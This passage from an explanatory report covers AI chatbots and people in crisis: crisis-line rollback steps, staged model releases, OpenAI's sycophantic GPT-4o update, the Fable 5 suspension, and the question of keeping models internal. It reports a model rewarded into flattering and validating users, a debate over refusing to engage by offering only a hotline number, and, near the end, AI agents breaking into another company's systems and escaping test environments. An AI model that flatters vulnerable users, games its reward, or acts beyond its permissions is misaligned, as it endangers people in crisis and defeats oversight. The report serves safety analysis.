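| Trigger for a pause | The AI encourages harm or fails to act on a danger the caller revealed, the nightly test finds 15 or more skipped questions, or the supervisor judges that the AI is unsafe | Shift supervisor, without further approval |
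| Within 15 minutes | New contacts go to counsellors, and to neighbouring lines when no counsellor is free | Shift supervisor |
| Within 30 minutes | Counsellors take over live AI conversations, most urgent first; anyone still waiting sees the prewritten message | Counsellors on shift |
| Within 2 hours | Transcript reviewers and on-call staff start answering contacts; neighbouring lines prepare for about eight extra contacts a day each | Operations manager |
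| Same day | The line preserves all logs, tells the supplier and any authority it must notify, and decides whether a lesser degree of rollback would be safe | Technical lead and clinical lead |
| Within 24 hours | A separate flagger screens every conversation since the fault began; outside reviewers read the flagged ones; counsellors start calling the people affected | Clinical lead |
| Within 7 days | The line publishes a notice with the affected dates, continues reading the remaining transcripts, and starts recruiting if it doesn't expect the AI back soon | Chief executive |
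| Before any restart | The cause is known, the corrected AI has passed the acceptance sheet, and it begins again at an early stage with its count of clean contacts at zero | Clinical lead and a senior counsellor from outside the project |

Everyone named on the page needs a deputy, because the AI may fail when that person is away, such as on a public holiday. The supervisor's pause button also has to work when the supplier's website is down.

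## How AI developers stage and reverse model releases

Many people in a crisis open a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT instead of contacting a crisis line. The chatbot's developer can change or remove the model behind it at any time.

### People in crisis who use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at over 1.35 million by applying the same percentage to 900 million users instead of 800 million, so the increase reflects ChatGPT's growth, not a new measurement. The 988 network has received about 113,000 contacts a week since July 2022. That number isn't strictly comparable to the ChatGPT estimates, since ChatGPT's users live all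 over the world and not everyone who contacts 988 is suicidal.

The percentage is uncertain. OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find enough of these conversations. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The software may also miss people who only hint at their plans.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to better handle conversations about self-harm and suicide. In the company's automated tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations of this kind, the new version met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. Outside experts told NPR (2026) in July that general chatbots had become much safer over the past year.

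In May 2026 OpenAI added a kind of handoff from ChatGPT to someone the user knows. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can name a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person and warns that OpenAI may do so too. Trained staff then review the conversation, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the risk looks serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that includes none of the chat.

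Trusted Contact helps only people who have set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who had never used ChatGPT created an account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only when a colleague insisted. She was using voice mode, where OpenAI says the feature doesn't work yet, so a typed conversation might have gone better. But the reporter, who already used ChatGPT, had never received a notice about the feature. OpenAI says adoption has been good but gave NPR no numbers.

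Human review could also become a bottleneck. If 5% of the 1.35 million users had a Trusted Contact and each needed one five-minute review a week, the reviews would take 5,625 hours a week, full-time work for about 140 people.

### From internal use to wide release

The leading developers now release their strongest models in steps. Employees use a model first, then outside testers try to break it, then selected customers get access, and finally the public does. Some models never go past the first step. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that the company had no plans to release.

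Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

When AI developers limit access to a model, they usually give it to companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and that OpenAI was preparing to give a similar model only to a small set of companies. The public did get Fable 5, a restricted version of the later Mythos 5, according to Newsday.

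The gates between these steps have mostly concerned hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The gate worked as it should, but security companies with early access look for software flaws, and their engineers are unlikely to tell the model that they are suicidal. Limited access therefore reveals little about how a model treats people in crisis, most of whom will first use it after its general release.

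### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

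OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several measures and rewarding high totals. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main measure and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main measure counts for 70% of the total, the honest reply totals 6.8 and the flattering one 6.2. If it counts for 50%, the honest reply totals 6 and the flattering one 7. OpenAI believes something similar happened when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

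The update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who had spent time with the model said it felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

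Trials that measure whether users like a model tend to pass models that flatter them. Someone in despair may well approve of a reply that agrees with them.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to act, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

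That is fast compared with the benefits agencies, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the October estimate of 0.15% had applied then, about 750,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent that week, though not all would have used GPT-4o.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference.

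### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some described the old model as a companion they had lost. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million people, some of whom may also be counted in the suicide estimate. Suddenly losing a familiar model could be very distressing for someone in that group.

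But the users' attachment doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for them. In OpenAI's October comparison, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. A developer might therefore be right to retire a model and still do harm by retiring it overnight. It could give notice, let people try the replacement while the old model is still available, and watch for users who react badly. These precautions matter less when a model is encouraging self-harm, because each extra day of access is then more dangerous.

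### Two models that went offline on a Friday night

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required the company to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

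Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message included an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

People using Anthropic's apps lost any Fable 5 session they had open, and new sessions ran on their usual model or on Opus 4.8. 9to5Mac reports that outside businesses' requests to Fable 5 returned errors and that Anthropic asked those businesses to update their software to use another of its models. Public accounts cover these instructions in much more detail than how particular businesses coped. Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, so most customers probably hadn't had time to depend on it.

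A crisis line that had built its chatbot on Fable 5 would have lost it on a Friday night, when counsellors may already be busy. The line could have switched to Opus 4.8 in a few minutes by changing the model's name in its software. But if it had never tested Opus 4.8 with its own instructions and safety questions, it would have had to choose between an untested AI and no AI. A backup model that had already passed the acceptance sheet would have helped, preferably one from another developer, since an order could cover everything one company offers.

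In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A crisis line that asked callers for a passport would probably drive some of them away.

The government later allowed Anthropic to give certain trusted partners access. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. On 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

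The government cited national security as the reason for the order but gave few details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders can't check the government's evidence. The company did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the actual process arbitrary.

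The rules have since become more formal, but they are still not public. The government reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for new models in August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear which models the framework covers. While the conditions remain secret, a developer's customers can't tell how likely they are to lose access to a model or what would restore it.

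### What carries over from crisis lines

The April 2025 update is a good argument for setting written conditions for release. If OpenAI had had a rule that any unexplained unease among its expert testers would delay a launch, it would have had to investigate before releasing the update. Such a rule would also cause some pointless delays, because testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change in tone. But a week's delay does little harm when the previous version still works.

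Changes to a model need testing in combination, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. A crisis line can ask its supplier for a version of a model that won't change, but someone using ChatGPT at home gets whatever version OpenAI is running that day, so only OpenAI's own change control protects them.

Delayed harm may be a bigger problem for a general chatbot than for a crisis line. OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days because people could see it in single replies, but reliance on a chatbot can build over months. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR, which has the nearly 1,800-page record of the conversations, reports that neither her parents nor her human therapist knew she was suicidal. A trial lasting a few days can't show whether a model makes people more or less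 likely to confide in other people.

Usage figures wouldn't reveal it either, because someone who talks to a chatbot every night and to nobody else looks like a satisfied customer. A crisis line at least knows that a caller who hangs up may have needed more help. Developers could ask a random sample of consenting users a month later how they are doing and whether they have told anyone about their problems. The answers would miss people who had died or declined to take part, as a crisis line's follow-up calls do.

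### Where the comparison breaks down

A small crisis line has too few high-risk callers to measure how often rare failures happen, but ChatGPT has enough users. The hypothetical line with 200 contacts a day gets about 40 high-risk callers a day. About 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a new model given to a random 1% of users would be used by about 13,500 of them a week. The rule of three then gives the time each service would need to rule out a given failure rate.

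| Failure rate to rule out | At-risk people needed, with no failures | Crisis line at full traffic | ChatGPT at 1% of users | Failures per week if ChatGPT's true rate were this high for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 days | Under 2 days | 1,350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 years | 16 days | 135 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 205 years | More than 4 years | 1 or 2 |

OpenAI can collect as much evidence from ChatGPT in about two weeks as the crisis line could in two years. OpenAI also needs more evidence, because a failure rate that might never hurt anyone on a small line would affect many people every week on ChatGPT. For a failure rate of one in a million, even OpenAI couldn't get that evidence from a 1% stage in a reasonable time.

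These times depend on the same optimistic assumptions as the earlier ones for the crisis line. Reading 30,000 conversations at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, so software would have to do most of the reading. Human reviewers would also disagree about some replies, since the clinicians who rated model replies for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time.

A general chatbot also differs in having no human service behind it. If OpenAI withdraws a model, it can restore an older one, but it never employed counsellors who could take over. The closest equivalent to a service rollback would be sending everyone in crisis to existing hotlines. Those hotlines didn't agree to be OpenAI's backup and, like South Korea's 109 line, may already be missing calls.

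A developer's decisions also affect services it doesn't know about. When it withdraws a model, every business that pays to use that model has to react at once, whereas a crisis line that pauses its AI affects its own callers and perhaps those of a few neighbouring lines. Announcing retirement dates in advance helps businesses prepare for planned withdrawals, but not for one forced by a sudden government order.

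Rolling back an open-weight model may be impossible. Anyone can download and run a copy, and Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. If a model turns out to encourage suicide, its developer can publish a warning and a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. This lack of control also protects a crisis line that runs its own copy from suddenly losing its model. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore finish long tests of crisis conversations first, perhaps by offering the model for a few months through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off.

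### Whether a chatbot should refer people or keep helping

Under one cautious policy, a chatbot responds to any sign of suicide risk with a hotline number and little else. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protects developers from lawsuits more than it protects users. A teenager who mentions their distress for the first time and gets a standard message may feel rejected and not try again. Some people can't afford the help on offer or have had a bad experience with it.

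The paper proposes that chatbots act like the teachers and religious leaders who learn to recognise a crisis without being clinicians. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, stay in the conversation, and work out a next step the person might take. It could help them write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. Several of the paper's authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes chatbots, and the paper suggests legal protection for developers who follow such guidelines. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want independent evidence.

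The opposing view is that a chatbot that listens well may keep people from getting better help. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes ChatGPT prevented her daughter from opening up to others. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess suicide risk and can get them into care.

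Neither side wants a repeat of Rottenberg's case, in which ChatGPT recommended 988 and kept talking to her. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Kaveladze and colleagues also want the chatbot to say that human support is more reliable, and to recommend emergency care even when the user resists. They limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether more conversation makes a person more or less ready to contact someone.

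A developer could test whether people in crisis are more likely to speak to a human when a chatbot refers them promptly or when it stays and helps them make the call. It could randomly assign consenting adults to one version or the other, then ask them a day and a month later whether they had spoken to anyone. Both versions would need to bring in a human immediately if a suicide attempt seemed imminent. Until someone runs such a trial, continuing to talk while working toward human contact seems the better default, mainly because a referral doesn't help someone who won't call or whose call nobody answers.

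Trusted Contact might help some people who won't call a stranger. Participants in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that Trusted Contact will reach people who have never told anyone they are suicidal, because many suicidal people believe they are a burden. Wilcox would ideally offer it to all users before any emergency, which OpenAI could do on the sign-up screen.

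### Whether keeping a model internal is safer

A developer that doubts a model is safe can decide not to release it. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

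Holding a model back has clear advantages for people in crisis. The public can't come to rely on a model that only employees use, and the developer can switch it off without disrupting anyone else's service. The developer also gains time to find faults. But if the new model handles crises better than the public one, people in danger have to keep using the worse one.

Restricting a model to internal use does much less to contain it if it can act on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Anthropic and Meta have reported models getting out of their restricted test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that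 the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

A model that writes the company's code, generates training data or has network access is already affecting the world outside the test, even if its internal use resembles shadow mode. A developer that uses such a model internally still needs limits on what the model can access, people who review what it does, and someone on every shift who can switch it off. Outside testers should have access too, because far fewer people can notice a fault in a model that the public never sees.
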